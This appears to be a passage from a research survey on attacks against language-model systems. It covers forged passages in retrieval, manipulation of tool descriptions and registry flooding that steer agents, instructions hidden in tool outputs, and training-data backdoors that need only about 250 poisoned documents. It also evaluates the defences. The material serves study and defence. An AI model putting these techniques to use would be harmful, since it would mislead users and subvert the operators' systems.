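Some attacks work only when a forged passage is combined with a genuine one. Suppose a genuine passage reports that a bridge opened a year after the town's station, and a forged one dates the station to 1951. Neither passage dates the bridge to 1952, but a model that combines them will. Dahal and Xiong call this *split knowledge* and tested it on 311 HotpotQA questions. They ran the model with the full retrieved set, without the forged passage, without the genuine one, and without either. A case is strict if the model gives the target answer only with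 the full set.

| Search software and model | Target answers | Not given by the clean system | Forgery sufficient | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 27 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 18 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 18 | 16 | 14 | 0 |

Strict cases were rare, and most successful forgeries worked without the honest passage they were designed to use. The attack is much weaker than PoisonedRAG, but it creates a problem for attribution. In a strict case, removing either the honest passage or the forged one reverses the answer, so the two have equal removal scores and an investigator would have to check the facts in both.

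TrustRAG stopped six of the seven strict cases in the first row, but the number of target answers counted by text match rose from 27 to 37.

### Finding a forgery after the attack

Removal works well for tracing a single forgery, given the result of 45 out of 46, but Dahal and Xiong didn't measure how often removing an honest passage would also have changed the answer. ContextCite also relies on removals, so it should have a similar strength and the same difficulty with duplicates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed detecting poisoned text as one of its uses.

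Attention weights are quicker to compute, because the model produces them while it writes the answer. They indicate how strongly each word of the output draws on each word of the input. Choudhary and colleagues add up the attention from the answer to each passage and convert the totals into shares. A successful forgery tends to have an unusually large share, wherever it is in the prompt. Given a clean retrieved set and a poisoned one, they identified the poisoned set 78% of the time on average by picking the one with more uneven shares, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered only successful attacks, and an operator wouldn't normally have a clean set for comparison.

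Their filter doesn't need one. If the shares vary by more than a fixed threshold, it removes the passage with the largest share, recalculates, and repeats until the variation is small enough or it has removed as many passages as the attacker is assumed to control. On Natural Questions, with one forged passage in ten, the filter lowered the average attack success rate from 22% to 7% across five models and two attacks. Accuracy without an attack fell from 60% to 57%. The filter was least effective on a small DeepSeek-R1 model, where hidden instructions still worked in 19% to 29% of cases, compared with 33% without the filter.

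The method assumes that forgeries are a minority and that at least two honest passages support the right answer. If only one does, it may draw the largest share of attention, and the filter could remove it. Attackers can also write passages that draw less attention. Choudhary and colleagues tested their own adaptive attacks on only 20 questions per dataset, and the attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time. Each attack needed full access to the model and the other passages, and up to 10,000 seconds of computation.

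Tracing tools have more information to work with, because they start after a user has reported a wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, present one called RAGOrigin:

1. Rank the collection by similarity to the question and divide it into groups of k passages.
2. Have the model answer from each group in turn, and stop once enough groups no longer produce the reported answer.
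3. Score each passage in these groups on its similarity to the question, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much it contributes to the wrong answer.
4. Average the scores and use a clustering method to separate forged passages from honest ones.

RAGOrigin searches beyond the original top k documents, so it can find forgeries that a simple removal test would miss, including those that would move up if the operator deleted the first few. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed eight other methods across seven datasets and 15 attacks, three of them designed to evade it. RAGOrigin depends on users to notice and honestly report errors, so an attack that fools every reader would never trigger it.

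RAGForensics, an earlier tracing tool that uses a language model to judge retrieved passages, can also serve as a filter. Tan and colleagues tested it on two models and three datasets. With the filter, attacks succeeded 3% to 10% of the time, compared with 18% to 48% without a defence. When there was no attack, the filter lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 61% to 41%, but raised it slightly on another dataset.

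### Predicting which questions an attacker can exploit

Detecting a forgery is easier than predicting where one would succeed, because the forged text is already present and can be measured. None of these studies computed a score for each question or passage position on the clean system and then tested whether it predicted where later attacks succeeded. They therefore provide no evidence that ContextCite, attention or removal scores identify exploitable questions or positions in advance.

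Dahal and Xiong grouped the 100 HotpotQA questions by how much of the genuine supporting evidence was still in the retrieved set after they planted one passage.

| Honest evidence retrieved | Questions | Target answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Some | 57 | 31 | 54% |
| None | 22 | 19 | 86% |

Attacks worked far more often when the model had no genuine evidence to compare with the forgery. An operator could estimate a question's vulnerability before an attack by counting the retrieved passages that support the answer. The table isn't a proper test of this estimate, because Dahal and Xiong formed the groups after planting the forgeries, and some of the target answers might have appeared without an attack. Even with all the genuine evidence present, almost half of the answers contained the target, so well-supported questions are still at risk.

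The position of a forgery in the prompt seems to matter little. Dekel and colleagues got similar results when they put it at the beginning, at the end and in random places. They also tested whether forgeries work better when their content is closer to that of the honest passages. With ordinary attention, forgeries far from the honest passages succeeded 34% of the time and nearer ones 39%. With two other kinds of search software, the far and near rates were 47% and 50% for one, and 53% and 51% for the other. Distance is too weak a predictor to be useful, and an evaluator can't calculate it without the attacker's text.

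There is slightly more evidence on how to predict which systems are vulnerable. The table gives the accuracy of the five models Yang and colleagues tested. In the mixed collection, corrupted documents outnumbered accurate ones by 12 to 1, and about 79% of the retrieved text was corrupted. The last column gives each model's lowest accuracy across 12 kinds and degrees of corruption.

| Model | No documents | Mixed collection | Worst condition |
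|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 95.0% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 82.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 81.6% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 74.7% | 23.1% |

How much a model knows without documents poorly predicts how well it resists false ones. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.2, and Qwen3-32B did better than Opus 4.6 without documents but far worse in the worst condition. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating accuracy on the mixed collection as a measure of the worst case. They are right about its size, since Qwen3-32B scored 81.6% on the mixed collection but 29.3% in the worst case. However, both measures rank the systems in this table in the same order, contrary to their claim that confusing the two reverses the ranking.

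That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only five models and the same software wrote the corrupted documents for both columns, so the score and the test use the same attack. The comparison is worth repeating with corrupted documents from a different source.

### What certified systems achieve

Certified systems limit the effect of forged passages when these are a minority of those retrieved, but the limit may apply to something other than the answer. RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues' system that reads passages separately, does certify the answer, but only for 38% of questions in the test described earlier. It offers no protection once more than half of the retrieved passages are forged.

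Most published comparisons test such systems only against known attacks. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests with one forged passage in ten, attacks succeeded against RobustRAG's keyword version only 1% to 7% of the time. Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 23, 16 and 11 percentage points on three datasets, and GPT-4o's by 1 to 6. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that require combining facts from several documents.

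Tan and colleagues compared RobustRAG with their own system, PRA-RAG, using eight retrieved passages and a poisoning rate of 20%. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack, and attack success rate.

| Model and dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 61 / 26 / 46% | 67 / 66 / 9% | 60 / 62 / 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 55 / 17 / 48% | 57 / 56 / 24% | 49 / 37 / 3% |
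| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 67 / 31 / 45% | 48 / 40 / 8% | 53 / 49 / 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 55 / 23 / 43% | 44 / 31 / 10% | 50 / 49 / 0% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate in every row, but with Mistral-7B on HotpotQA it answered far fewer questions correctly under attack than RobustRAG did. An operator who cares more about correct answers than about avoiding the attacker's answer would therefore prefer RobustRAG to PRA-RAG there. Without an attack, RobustRAG slightly raised Mistral-7B's accuracy, whereas it greatly lowered accuracy in Choudhary and colleagues' tests, so its effect on accuracy in one setting doesn't reliably predict its effect in another. RobustRAG took about 27 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 6 for PRA-RAG.

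PRA-RAG's certificate probably doesn't cover this experiment, because it requires more than half of the subsets to be free of forgeries. Eight passages form 56 subsets of three. One forged passage leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the certificate holds for at most one forged passage in eight, or 12.5%. It would hold for two forged passages if the subsets were pairs, and for three if they were single passages. But Tan and colleagues found that larger subsets gave a tighter limit on how far the combined text can shift, so an operator who wants to tolerate more forgeries has to accept a looser limit.

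The certified limits are loose. Across the attacks, models and datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, the average limit ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two texts 90 degrees apart count as having nothing in common, so many of these limits allow the combined text to change completely.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, prove a guarantee about filtering. Their system runs each passage through a separate model together with the question, and records how the passage shifts that model's internal values. After subtracting the average shift, it finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts, which like the ordinary median can withstand corruption of almost half the data. It then keeps the passages that are closest to this point and to their neighbours. The theorem states that the surviving passages contain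 no forgeries if

- fewer than half of the retrieved passages are forged,
- the honest passages cause similar shifts, and
- every forged passage is separated from every honest one by a minimum angle.

An operator can't check the last condition without knowing which passages are forged. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will meet it, and say their method should work when it holds. A guarantee of this kind doesn't limit the leverage of an attacker who can write a passage that causes the same shift as an honest one. Dekel and colleagues found that forgeries close to the honest passages worked about as well as distant ones, though they measured closeness in a different model. This suggests that trying to write such a passage might make the attack only slightly less effective.

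## Tool choice and tool outputs

An agent with many tools usually chooses one in two steps, much as a RAG system finds and reads documents. First, search software compares the user's request with the text about each tool and passes the k closest matches to the language model. The model then reads each candidate's name, description and parameter list, picks a tool, and fills in its parameters, the inputs it needs to run. The model has no access to the tool's code, so nothing in this process checks that the tool does what its description says.

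Publishers write all of this text. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) reports that open registries, including the official one for the Model Context Protocol, require little more than a free account or a cheap web domain to publish. By default, they don't vet identities, limit the number of tools or review the text in advance. A publisher doesn't control the user's request or the text of rival tools, and usually doesn't control the order in which the client lists the candidates.

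The order of the tools has a large effect on which one a model uses. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 two tools with the same description and parameters, and the model correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The studies below rotate, balance or shuffle the order so that position doesn't distort the results.

### What predicts ordinary choices

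*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models choose between tools that do the same job. The researchers built ten groups of five such tools, for tasks such as weather forecasts and translation, and wrote 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times, moving a different tool to the top of the list each time. An unbiased model would choose each tool 20% of the time, but all seven chose some tools far more often than others.

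The researchers measured differences between two sets of choices by *total variation*, the share of choices that would have to move to turn one set into the other. If Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of tool i before and after a change, it is

- TV = ½ · (the sum of |Pᵢ − Qᵢ| over all tools)

If five tools have shares of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and a change swaps the shares of the first and last, the total variation is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. No tool's share can rise by more than the total variation, but a large total variation doesn't show which tools gained.

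Next they correlated the 50 tools' shares with seven features of their text. Each tool had two descriptions, one of the specific function and one of the provider's whole package.

| Feature | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of request to function description | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of request to package description | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Number of promotional words | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
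| Number of parameters | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.19 |

Similarity between the request and the function description was the best predictor, but only the values of 0.33 and 0.41 were statistically significant. A linear regression on all seven features explained between 14% and 39% of the variation, depending on the model. The 14% was for GPT-4.1 mini, and seven unrelated features would explain about that much by chance in a sample of 50, so the regression found nothing reliable for that model.

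These correlations describe differences between existing tools. Blankenstein and colleagues also changed the text and measured how far the choices moved. The results for Gemini, averaged over the ten groups, include

| Change | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Scramble every tool's description and parameter descriptions | 0.450 |
| Scramble only the most popular tool's description | 0.419 |
| Swap the descriptions of the most and least popular tools | 0.338 |

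Scrambling a field is close to masking it, so the first two rows measure how much the model's choices depend on that field. They show that the model uses descriptions, but not how far an attacker could move its choices, because a publisher can't scramble rivals' text and has no reason to scramble their own. The swap is closer to an attack, since it gives an unpopular tool better text. It reversed the two tools' popularity in one group and changed almost nothing in another, so the average of 0.338 is a poor guide to any single case.

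Text in a model's training data can also make the model choose a tool more often. Further training Qwen3-8B on 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one tool raised that tool's share of choices from 0.6% to 12.8%.

### Changing one field at a time

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, October 2026) used more recent models and varied each field separately. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks, including sending email and placing orders. They offered each model two, three or five tools that could all do the job and differed only in the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameter list. The alternatives reflect variation among published tools. For example, the researchers found 78 different parameter lists among 169 published tools named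 "send_email".

They fitted a model in which each tool has a score and the chance of choosing tool i is

- P(i) = e^(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / (the sum of e^(βxⱼ + γⱼ) over all candidates j)

where xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common form of the field (or, for descriptions, the fuller one) and 0 otherwise, and γᵢ is the effect of its position. A tool with x = 1 is then e^β times as likely to win as one with x = 0 in the same position.

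Parameter lists had the largest effects. With three candidates, the median size of the statistically clear effects (β) was 3.82 for parameter lists and 1.48 for server names. If position didn't matter and only one of the three tools had the favored form, a β of 3.82 would raise that tool's share from 33% to 96%, a total variation of 0.62, and a β of 1.48 would raise it to 69%, a total variation of 0.35. Fuller descriptions helped in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task and never clearly hurt. Tool names had a clear effect in only six of 29 combinations.

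In comparisons between two email tools, the result depends a lot on the exact wording. When neither tool is changed, balancing the order gives each one half of the choices, so the total variation can be at most 0.50.

| Change to one tool | Its share of choices across models | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameter "to" as "recipient_id" | 1–10% | 0.40–0.49 |
| Rename "to" as "receiver" | 35–51% | 0.15 or less |
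| Rename "body" as "text" | 45–55% | 0.05 or less |
| Add an optional "cc" field | 45–63% | 0.13 or less |
| Add "cc" when the request asks for a copy | 100% | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models interpret "recipient_id" as an identifier instead of an email address. Adding the same explanation to both tools' parameters almost removed the difference, which supports this. The wording of a user's request also affects tool choice. Most models preferred separate fields for a code repository's owner and name, but the preference weakened in every model when the request gave both as a single path, and it reversed in Qwen.

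In BiasBusters, by contrast, changes to parameters alone had the least effect. The two results are compatible because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameters' descriptions in every tool at once, which gives no tool an advantage, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure in only some of the candidate tools. A field can therefore seem unimportant when an evaluator scrambles it in every tool, yet still determine which tool the model chooses when one publisher changes it.

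An attacker may find the parameter list more useful for avoiding a disadvantage than for gaining an advantage. A tool that uses "to" beats a rival that uses "recipient_id", but gains nothing over one that also uses "to", so the attacker's leverage depends on how well rivals have written their parameter lists.

### How far deliberate edits go

Li and colleagues chose forms that are already in use. An attacker can write anything, so measuring leverage requires a search for the most effective text. Faghih and colleagues paired each tool with a copy that had the same parameters and an edited description, and tested both orders. One added sentence, which praised the tool and urged its use, had these effects:

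| Model | Edited copy used correctly | Original used correctly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.3% | 10.5% | 7.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 8.5% | 7.84 |

GPT-4.1 sometimes called both tools. It used at least one correctly in 78.9% of cases, but correctly used the original and not the edited copy in only 0.6%. Qwen never used both correctly in the same case, and 89% of its correct uses were of the edited copy, a total variation distance of 0.39 from an even split.

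The sentence was the best of six wordings on the same test cases, so luck may have contributed to the ratios. But it did even better on a larger set of 1,316 cases, about 60% of them new, with ratios of 8.3 for GPT-4.1 and 19 for Qwen.

Combining several kinds of claim can be less effective than adding a single sentence. The combination raised the ratios above 11 for both models in the first test. But across ten models, the combined text averaged 56.3% use against 18.3% for the original, while the single sentence averaged 81.8% against 7.3%. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the combined text was used only slightly more than the original, but the model chose the tool with the single sentence every time it used either tool correctly. An evaluator who tested only the combined text would have greatly underestimated how much an attacker could influence o4-mini.

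*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates the search with a language model that rewrites a tool's name and description, measures how often an agent chooses the tool across 100 requests, and uses the result to guide the next rewrite. After ten rounds it keeps the best version. The researchers compared this method with a fixed promotional text and tested a defence in which the agent's model first rewrites every description in neutral language. The table gives the target tool's share of choices among five candidates.

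| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed text | ToolTweak, defended | Fixed text, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |
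| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |

ToolTweak raised the share of almost every tool in every model. Part of the gain comes from reporting the best of ten rounds. If a tool's true share were 20% and ten edits did nothing to change it, testing each edit on a fresh sample of 100 requests would produce a best score of about 26% on average. This effect could explain much of Llama's rise to 34%, but not DeepSeek's rise to 82%.

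The fixed text beat ToolTweak on five of the six models without the defence and on none with it, so adding a defence may change how attacks rank. When the attacker optimized the text against the defended agent, shares rose again, to 59.7% for DeepSeek and 46.7% for Qwen, slightly higher than Qwen's share without the defence.

ToolTweak's attacker could not change parameter lists, which Li and colleagues later found to have the largest effects. In registries where publishers write these lists too, an attacker may have more influence than the table shows.

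### Features that are rare in ordinary tools

Promotional words had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.13 with tool choice in BiasBusters. Sneh and colleagues used a benchmark of the same design, with ten tasks and five tools for each. In their tests, a few promotional sentences raised a tool's share of selections from about 20% to between 38% and 90%. The results may differ because a correlation depends on how common a feature is as well as how strong its effect is.

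Suppose a certain phrase raises a tool's share by b, a proportion p of tools have it, and everything else makes shares vary with a standard deviation of s. The proportion of the variation that the phrase explains is

- r² = b²p(1 − p) / ( b²p(1 − p) + s² )

If b is 0.6 and s is 0.25, r² is 0.59 when half of the tools have the phrase and 0.10 when one tool in 50 has it. In both cases, adding the phrase to any tool raises that tool's share by 60 percentage points. If no tool has the phrase, the data contain no information about its effect.

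A regression coefficient is better than a correlation because it estimates b directly. But if only one tool in 50 contains the phrase, the coefficient's standard error would be about 0.25, and the estimate would depend entirely on that tool. An analyst who removed outliers might delete the only evidence of the phrase's effect.

A feature can also be more effective when few tools have it, because tools compete with each other. Li and colleagues compared three tools for sending email, giving either one or two of them a fuller description. For Gemini, the effect of the fuller description was 3.50 when one tool had it and −1.83 when two did. For DeepSeek, the effects were 3.86 and zero. Combining the two cases gave an effect of only 0.55 for Gemini. The average effect over ordinary tools can therefore be small even when the first publisher to use a feature gains a large advantage.

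Rarity may not fully explain the weak correlations in BiasBusters. BiasBusters counted words such as "efficient" and "robust", while the fixed text in ToolTweak made explicit claims and asked the agent to use the tool. Milder wording may have little effect. When Faghih and colleagues rewrote descriptions in a more professional tone, the result averaged 46.6% against 44.0% across ten models. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by adding the words that BiasBusters counted to randomly chosen tools.

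Searching for unusual phrases wouldn't find every attack. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) optimized the descriptions of malicious tools to read like those of the genuine tools they imitate. They report an average success rate of 83.23%, and up to 92.13% on GPT-5, which they had not used to optimize the attack. The best of several detectors caught only 4.25% of the descriptions.

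### Filling the candidate list

In all of these experiments, the genuine tools were still on the list. Jawad and Brunel's attack, ToolFlood, displaces them by adding tools whose descriptions are close in meaning to many likely requests. They tested it on a catalogue of 11,759 tools, from which the search software picks five for each request. The attacker knows 100 sample requests for a task, but not the genuine tools or the search software. An average of 145 added tools, 1.2% of the catalogue, filled all five places on the list for 91% of new requests for the same task.

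Smaller budgets also worked. The table gives a lower bound on the leverage curve, because the attacker's tools are never chosen before they exist.

| Tools added | Agent chooses an attacker's tool | Attacker's tools fill the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 31% |
| 10 | 81% | 61% |
| 15 | 86% | 71% |
| 20 | 91% | 77% |
| 25 | 93% | 81% |

With a threshold of 50%, the breakdown budget is at most five tools. When the catalogue included 200 added tools that were not written for the target requests, the agent chose one of them at most 1% of the time, so testing with random additions would have made the catalogue look safe.

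Defences that look for suspicious text did little. With 100 added tools, the attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with or without a filter for hidden instructions, because the tool descriptions contain none. Limiting each publisher to two of the five places on the list lowered the rate to 41.4% when all the added tools came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could still fill all five places, so the attacker's budget is best measured in accounts, and the strength of the defence depends on how hard it is to open one.

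A defence against persuasive tool descriptions can make it easier for an attacker to gain selections by adding more tools. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could do the job and then picked one at random, which removed most of the bias. Descriptions no longer matter once a tool is on the list, but the number of tools an attacker has there does. An attacker with one of five suitable tools is chosen 20% of the time, and with four more tools, 56% of the time (five in nine). Random selection would therefore work better with a limit on the number of tools per publisher.

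### Certificates for sampled tool pools

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, estimate how often an agent chooses a suitable tool when other people keep adding misleading ones. One trial has these steps:

1. Draw a user's request at random.
2. Have a language model write five new tools and add them to a pool of 300.
3. Let the search software pick ten candidates and the agent choose one.
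4. Replace the five added tools with new ones, written in response to the agent's choice, and repeat until the agent has made ten choices.

A trial counts as a success only if all ten choices are suitable. From 1,000 trials, the researchers calculate the highest success probability consistent with the results at 95% confidence, and they call this upper bound a certificate. It shows that the agent is fragile and can't show that it is safe, whereas a certificate in the sense used for voting systems proves that an attack can't succeed.

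With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the bound was 0.20 when the added tools were unsuitable but had labels that made them look official or up to date. About 179 successes in 1,000 trials would give this bound. A single wrong choice fails the whole trial, so the bound doesn't mean that 80% of the agent's choices were wrong. The bound was 0.50 with one choice per trial and 0.30 with five.

The failures came from both the search software, which left suitable tools off the list, and the agent, which chose wrongly from the list. When the added tools were near-copies of genuine ones, the search software dropped a suitable tool in 21% of trials in the first round and 89% within ten rounds. When the researchers made sure that a suitable tool was always on the list, the bound for the misleading labels rose only from 0.20 to 0.43. Even without search failures, then, the agent would get through all ten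 choices less than half of the time.

These numbers are averages over the tools that the generating model tends to write. If 𝒟 is that distribution of tool pools and s(pool) is the chance of success with a given pool, then

- the certificate bounds the average of s(pool) over 𝒟
- an attacker's leverage depends on the minimum of s(pool) over every pool the attacker could create

The agent's lowest success rate on any pool can't be higher than its average across pools, so a bound of 0.20 shows that its success rate on some pool is 0.20 or lower. Its rate on the worst pool might be zero. A high bound is much less informative. When the added tools served a related but different purpose, the bound was 0.75, which doesn't rule out a pool on which the agent always fails.

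When the model that generated the tools wasn't shown the agent's previous choices, the bound for misleading labels was 0.37 instead of 0.20, although the agent was the same. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator could lower the bound further. The bounds are still useful for comparing defences if the generator stays the same and is told about each defence. The best of five defences raised the bound for misleading labels only to 0.30.

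They also conclude that accuracy on ordinary tools poorly predicts the certified results. Their four agents scored between 0.71 and 0.77 without added tools, and about 0.20 with the most damaging ones. But the range of ordinary scores is too narrow to support a general conclusion, and the models were small (4 to 14 billion parameters).

### Tools that influence an agent without being called

A tool's description can affect an agent that never uses the tool. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker edits the descriptions of rarely used tools so that the agent calls a sensitive tool, such as one for payments, at the wrong time. The researchers edited the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each of four simulated workplaces, with GPT-4o as the agent. Five existing defences lowered the attack's success rate but left it fairly high. The agent still completed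 most of the users' tasks, so a user might not notice the extra action.

An operator who judges a tool's importance by how often the agent calls it would rate these tools close to zero. Removing an unused tool's original description would probably also change little. Both measures would miss this attack because they reflect the tool before anyone has edited it.

Shi and colleagues' own defence separates the tools into two lists. When a call doesn't fit the user's request, the defence moves that tool to the second list. The agent then plans its next step from each list separately, so descriptions in one can't affect the choice of tools in the other. They report that this reduced successful attacks to a negligible level and used about 1.5 times as many tokens. An earlier defence uses the model's attention, a kind of attribution, to look for edited descriptions. It requires access to the model's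 internals, which companies usually don't give their customers, and it detects edits that are already present but doesn't predict where an edit would work.

### Text that tools return

A tool's result can also carry an attacker's text into the model's input. The model sees the tool's description at every step, but instructions hidden in a result have no effect until the agent calls the tool. Suppose hidden instructions redirect an agent in 10% of the runs in which it reads them. If the agent calls the tool in 20% of runs, the attack succeeds in 2% of all runs. A publisher who edits the tool's description so that the agent calls it in 80% of runs would raise the success rate to 8% without changing the hidden instructions. An attacker who controls only a web page can't edit the description and has to wait for the agent to fetch the page.

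The experiments on tool choice measure only how often the agent calls the tool. The closest evidence on what it does next comes from Choudhary and colleagues' tests with retrieved documents, where hidden instructions succeeded far more often than false evidence. The models in those tests only had to write an answer, while an agent may need to take several steps, some of which may require a person's approval. An operator therefore can't use the success rates from those tests as the rate of harmful actions.

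To find out whether attribution predicts this risk, an evaluator could mask each tool's result in ordinary runs and use how often the agent's next action changes as a masking score. Hiding instructions in the same results would then show whether those with high scores are also the easiest to exploit. None of the studies of tool choice described here tested this, and either outcome is plausible. Masking would be a good guide if agents are more likely to follow instructions in results they usually act on, such as a list of tasks. But the model also reads results it hardly needs. If a payment agent checks the weather, masking the forecast would change nothing, yet an instruction hidden in it would enter the model's input just as one in an invoice would. Until someone has run this test on a given agent, a low masking score isn't a good reason to leave a tool's results unchecked.

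## Poisoned training data

Experiments with backdoors show that an attacker does not always need to plant more documents when a model's training set is larger. The millions or billions of clean documents in the set do not necessarily dilute the planted ones, so the largest models are not necessarily the hardest to poison.

### A budget that barely grows with the training set

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random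 positions and repeated every combination three times. The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200.

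| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Stating the breakdown point as a fraction would make the largest model look about 22 times as fragile as the smallest, although the attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents for both. If k documents are enough at any size, the breakdown point for a training set of n documents is k/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A fraction can also make a dangerous amount of poisoned data look small. A developer who considers 0.01% of poisoned tokens harmless would accept about 15,000 documents of this length in the largest training set, some 60 times as many as the attack needed.

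The smallest number of poisoned documents that works is at most 250. This attack failed with 100, so it needs more than that, but better-written documents might succeed with fewer.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not the share. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because the model has to learn from the trigger in several separate updates.

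They also fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones that Llama-3.1-8B needed to learn a backdoor. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

- success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving for β gives a number that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. A hundredfold increase, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. Training settings mattered more than the amount of data. Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to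 90.

### Why a trigger escapes dilution

A simple counting model explains most of this. Suppose a model learns what follows the trigger only from documents that contain it, k of them poisoned and c honest. The attacker's share of the relevant evidence is then

- k / (k + c)

If no honest document contains the trigger, c is zero and the share is 100%, however much other text there is. With an ordinary phrase as the trigger, the share would fall as the collection grows. If the phrase occurs in one honest document in a million, 250 poisoned documents provide 96% of the evidence in a collection of ten million documents, but only 2.4% in a collection of ten billion. This model is incomplete because it doesn't explain why 100 poisoned documents fail. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

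Overall accuracy depends on all the honest text, so the share of poison matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with a share ε of their text randomly corrupted and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law:

- Δ(ε) ≈ C · εᵃ

If the number of corrupted documents stays fixed, making the training set ten times as large divides ε by 10 and the damage by 10ᵃ. To keep the damage constant, an attacker would have to add corrupted documents in proportion to the clean text.

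The theory starts from the influence function. If the loss is smooth, corrupting a share ε moves the parameters from their clean optimum by about −εH⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian and g is the difference between the average gradients on corrupted and clean text. The loss on clean text is flat at its minimum, so a small move has no first-order effect on it, and the damage is

- Δ ≈ ½ ε² · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

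where G is the curvature of the loss used for evaluation. The exponent a should therefore be 2, and a tenfold reduction in ε should cut the damage a hundredfold. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

Halder and colleagues reproduce such exponents in a simplified regression problem where a few extreme examples carry much of the information. If the chance of an example larger than u falls as u^(−q), the exponent is q/(q + 2) when data are limited relative to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage by a factor of only about 4 when data are limited and 22 when they are plentiful. A small share of bad data can therefore do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. The language-model experiments used random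 corruption, and an attacker who chose the text might do more harm with the same share.

### Harder behaviours and later training

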